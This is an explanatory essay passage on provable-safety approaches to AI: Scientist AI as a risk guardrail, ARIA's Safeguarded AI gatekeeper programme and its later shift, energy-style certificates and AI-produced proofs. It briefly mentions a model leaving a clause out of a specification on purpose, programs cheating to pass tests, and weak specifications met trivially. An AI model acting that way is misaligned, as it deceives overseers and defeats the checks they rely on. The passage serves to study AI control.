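In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed keeping trained networks but using them to build a *Scientist AI*, which explains the world and answers questions but has no goals. One part produces theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Later that year Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea.

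Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the risk of their proposed actions. Suppose one theory, with a 97% chance of being right, implies that a new drug is harmless, and a rival theory, with a 3% chance, implies that it would seriously injure half the people who took it. An AI that used only the more probable theory would rate the drug as safe, but one that weighted both by their probability would put the risk of serious injury at 1.5% per person. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would then reject the drug.

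Working out the exact probability of every possible theory would take far too much computing. In the 2024 version that Dalrymple and colleagues summarise, a neural network learns to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability. In principle, further training makes it more accurate. Developers could also favour theories that people can read. People would design the standard the network is supposed to meet and the rule for acting on its estimates, but the network itself would still be trained.

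Yudkowsky had accepted trained vision systems in 2013 because they supply only beliefs, and Scientist AI applies much the same division to nearly everything an AI learns. Some risks remain, because the network may rarely produce the theory that matters, and training might give even a question-answering network an inner objective. The design also can't stop other people from choosing actions by asking a very good question-answerer which plan would work best.

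### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it in early 2024 around a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI act only when a proof showed that the action met a specification. Dalrymple planned to demonstrate this in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials, and he hoped for wide agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

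The plan changed as AI improved. ARIA had set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the specialised AI the programme needed, but it cancelled this part just before applications closed and moved the money to mathematical tools that AI systems could use. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and thought he would probably have rejected every team that applied.

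Nora Ammann, who later took over from Dalrymple, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, the programme's original hope, had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with computer security. An earlier American project had shown that this can work. Its verified software, which included the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

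Ammann wants to extend such guarantees to power grids and other systems that neural networks control, where a direct proof may not be feasible. One alternative is a *certificate*, which is hard to find but easy to check. For a marble in a bowl, the certificate is its energy. Friction keeps lowering the energy, so we know, without calculating the marble's path, that it will come to rest at the bottom. For a power grid, a network can learn a quantity that serves the same purpose. A small program then checks that this quantity always falls, and rejects it if it doesn't.

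Training produces the AI agents and some of the certificates, while people design the checking program and write or review the models and specifications. Ammann still expects AI's usefulness to depend partly on how reliable and aligned it is. One of her open questions is whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams can now apply at any time to build security software whose main properties have machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week periods, and a separate team attacks the results. The programme ends in 2027. Its current targets are useful, but meeting them would fall far short of guaranteeing what an AGI will do.

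### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. seL4, the operating system core on the helicopter, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it took around twenty person-years. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to reduce this work, because language models were quickly getting better at proving theorems.

In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If AI can produce and simplify proofs on this scale, proving things about ordinary software should take much less work.

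That makes several ideas in this field more practical. Amin's gate and Tegmark and Omohundro's locked machines both need a steady supply of proofs. Dalrymple also hopes that proof-checking will give AI companies a better way to train models. A program can cheat to pass a particular set of tests, but a proof has to cover every case.

Making proofs easier to find doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because no amount of searching can. It also doesn't supply the specification, and there is no exact, agreed statement of "this AI pursues the right goal". The Riemann hypothesis had such a statement, so someone who trusts the checking program can ignore the 76,000 lines and read only the statement and its definitions.

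Ammann expects the specifications and assumptions to become the main things people have to trust as AI takes over the rest, so her programme is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. These tools will matter more as AI also starts to draft the specifications, because no proof will fail if a model leaves out a clause, whether by accident or on purpose.

A weak specification can also be very easy to satisfy. Suppose the only requirement for a list-sorting program is that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short. Programmers know to fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but nobody knows everything that would have to be added to "don't harm people".
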